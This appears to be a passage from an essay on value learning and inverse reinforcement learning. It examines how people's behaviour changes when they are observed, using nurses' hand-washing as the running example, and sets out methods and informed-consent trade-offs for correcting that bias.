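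A learner therefore needs to know what its demonstrators believed. Ho, Cushman and colleagues describe a demonstration as an ordinary act that also carries a message, which works only if both sides understand that there is a message. The ultimatum game players who rejected more unfair offers when training an AI may have been sending a message. If so, their rejections are better evidence of how they want an AI to behave than of how they usually play.

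### Varying observation at random

The most direct way to measure *S* is to watch people at randomly chosen times and compare their behavior then with their behavior the rest of the time. With 100 records from each condition in the invented ward, the estimate of *S* would be 1.25, with a 95 percent interval of about 0.67 to 1.84. This estimate is imprecise but enough to show that being observed changes behavior.

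Varying other conditions is no substitute for varying whether people are watched, though it can help a learner recover a reward. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) proves that, under certain assumptions, a learner can recover a reward up to a constant by observing people in sufficiently different environments. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) extends this idea to several experts who share a reward but face different environments. Villin and colleagues' method chooses which environments to request and needed up to five times fewer demonstrations than the alternatives they tested.

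If a camera runs in every environment, these methods will recover the sum of *R* and *S* more efficiently. If it runs in only some, people act on different rewards in different environments, and a learner without data on where the camera ran may attribute the camera's effect to the environment.

A random schedule also works only if people know when they are being watched. Suppose nurses suspect a hidden observer and act as if watched during half of the supposedly unwatched time. They would wash their hands 45 percent of the time in that condition, and the estimate of *S* would be 0.61, about half its real value.

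Sometimes the records don't show when an observer was present. Benac, Hüyük and colleagues (2026) study this kind of missing information in *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. In their example, doctors give one treatment to the 25 percent of patients with low blood pressure and another to the rest, but the records omit blood pressure. A standard learner may conclude that the second treatment is better and that doctors choose the wrong one a quarter of the time.

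The method finds the smallest amount of extra information that would make the recorded actions look close to optimal. On a ward where an auditor was present only some of the time, it might show that the records leave out something important, but not whether that is the auditor or a busy shift. If an auditor was always present, there would be no unwatched records to compare with the watched ones. The method also assumes that the experts act nearly optimally, which is doubtful when nurses clean their hands less in private.

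### Discarding early footage and using sensors

If people get used to a camera, it makes sense to discard the first hours or days of footage. This is easy to do, but nobody knows how much to discard. The Tanzanian clinicians returned to normal within a single visit, while the hospital staff with tracking badges were still improving after a year. Even when behavior stops changing, it may still differ from how people act when they aren't watched.

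People's behavior can also change because they are learning. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) points out that earlier work on modeling people to infer their preferences assumed that their behavior stays fixed. A new nurse may wash her hands more often in her second month because she has learned the routine, or less often because she has stopped noticing the camera. Both effects could happen at once and cancel out.

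*R* may also change. Franklin and colleagues argue that behavior and preferences shape each other. A few months of washing hands for the camera could create a habit that lasts after the camera is gone. The opposite may have happened at the hospital units that gave up their badges, where hand washing fell below its original level. In either case, late footage would show people as they are after months of filming, which may differ from how they were before.

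Unobtrusive sensors reduce *S* instead of estimating it. They work well for recording simple acts such as pressing a dispenser, but a learner also needs to know what the person's options were. A count of dispenser uses doesn't show whether a nurse skipped the dispenser because she was lazy or because a patient had stopped breathing. Adding enough sensors to tell these cases apart would make the system harder to ignore.

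### Modeling the audience

A value learner can also work out what the person expects the observer to think. *Observer-Aware Probabilistic Planning Under Partial Observability* (2025) describes a model by Miura and Zilberstein in which an agent's payoff depends on what an observer comes to believe about it. On the ward, *S*(wash) would depend on how much washing improves the auditor's opinion of the nurse and how much she cares about that opinion.

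This is more realistic than a fixed *S*. It can explain why a hygiene specialist recorded higher compliance than a student in the same German unit, and why people might ignore a camera whose footage nobody watches. But the learner has to guess what the nurse thinks the auditor thinks. If all the records come from watched behavior, a wrong guess can fit them as well as a right one, and Milli and Dragan's results show that a better fit doesn't guarantee a better inference.

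### Asking people directly

A system can also ask for information it lacks. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, assume that people care about the features of a task they handle consistently, and that features they handle inconsistently need clarification. Their robot explains in plain language what it is unsure about and requests a demonstration. This method recovered people's rewards better than random requests or passive data collection.

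The method is weak when people are performing. A nurse who washes her hands every time the camera is on shows no variation, so the robot would treat the question as settled and never ask. If it did ask, she would probably give the approved answer.

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people typically compare two examples of behavior and the system infers a reward from their choices. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tried to get people to choose the way the learner assumes they do. They tried showing people the numbers behind a particular way of choosing, training people to choose that way, and rewording the question. Each method had a significant effect for at least one of the ways of choosing they tested. In a follow-up, though, training in one of those ways did not carry over to a new task, perhaps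 because people were tired.

This could work well for paid annotators who want to do the job properly. It is less promising for everyday life, because a nurse told to act as though nobody were watching would have to know how she behaves unwatched and be willing to let her employer see it.

### Reporting a range

A learner that has only watched records can still calculate how its conclusion depends on the assumed size of the observer effect. Suppose 60 percent of watched nurses wash their hands, and earlier research suggests that an observer multiplies the odds of handwashing by between 1 and 5. The unwatched rate could then be anywhere from 23 to 60 percent, or −1.20 to +0.41 in log-odds.

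The most useful number here is the odds ratio at which the conclusion reverses, which is 1.5. If being watched multiplies the odds of washing by more than that, nurses skip washing more often than they wash when unwatched. The odds ratio in Taiwan was more than twice as large, so a cautious learner shouldn't claim to know which option the nurses prefer. If 95 percent of watched nurses washed, the observer would have to multiply the odds by more than 19 to reverse the conclusion, and the learner could be much more confident.

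The range is only as reliable as the research behind it. An effect measured in hospital audits may not apply to a kitchen camera, and an observer can push behavior the other way, as colleagues did with the fruit pickers. But an assistant can often act sensibly without a precise estimate. For example, moving a dispenser closer to the bed would help whether nurses skip hand cleaning because they forget or because they are in a hurry.

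### The conflict with informed consent

Informed consent means telling people what a study will record and letting them refuse. Once told, they know they are being watched, so the learner loses the record of unwatched behavior it needs to estimate *R*. Recording them secretly solves this statistical problem but takes away their choice, and they may lose trust if they find out.

Researchers can reduce the conflict by separating consent from the moment of recording. For example, a family could agree in January to let a home device record ten unannounced hours during the year. By June, they may rarely think about it. Comparing those hours with openly filmed ones would give a rough estimate of *S* for that family, which the learner could use to correct the rest of the footage. The estimate would probably be too low, because some families would keep wondering whether the device was on. Families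 who refuse might also be the ones who react most to being recorded.

If researchers ask for permission after recording and let people delete footage they dislike, people may remove the arguments and keep the bedtime stories. Concern for their image then affects the data even though it didn't affect their behavior at the time. Participants should still be able to delete footage, but the researchers should report how much they removed.

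Sensors that count acts without identifying anyone are less intrusive than recordings, and a hospital could tell staff about them. They can measure how common a behavior is on a ward, but an assistant can't learn from them what a particular nurse wants. Recordings in homes and hospitals also include visitors, children and patients, who may not have agreed to be recorded.

Refusing consent may indicate which behavior a person wants an assistant to learn from. Someone who agrees to be filmed at work but not at home may want the assistant to learn from their best behavior, or may just want privacy. A learner can't tell which from the refusal, but a researcher could ask. Even a person who is happy to be recorded in private may not want an assistant to act on everything it learns, such as how often they eat ice cream at midnight.
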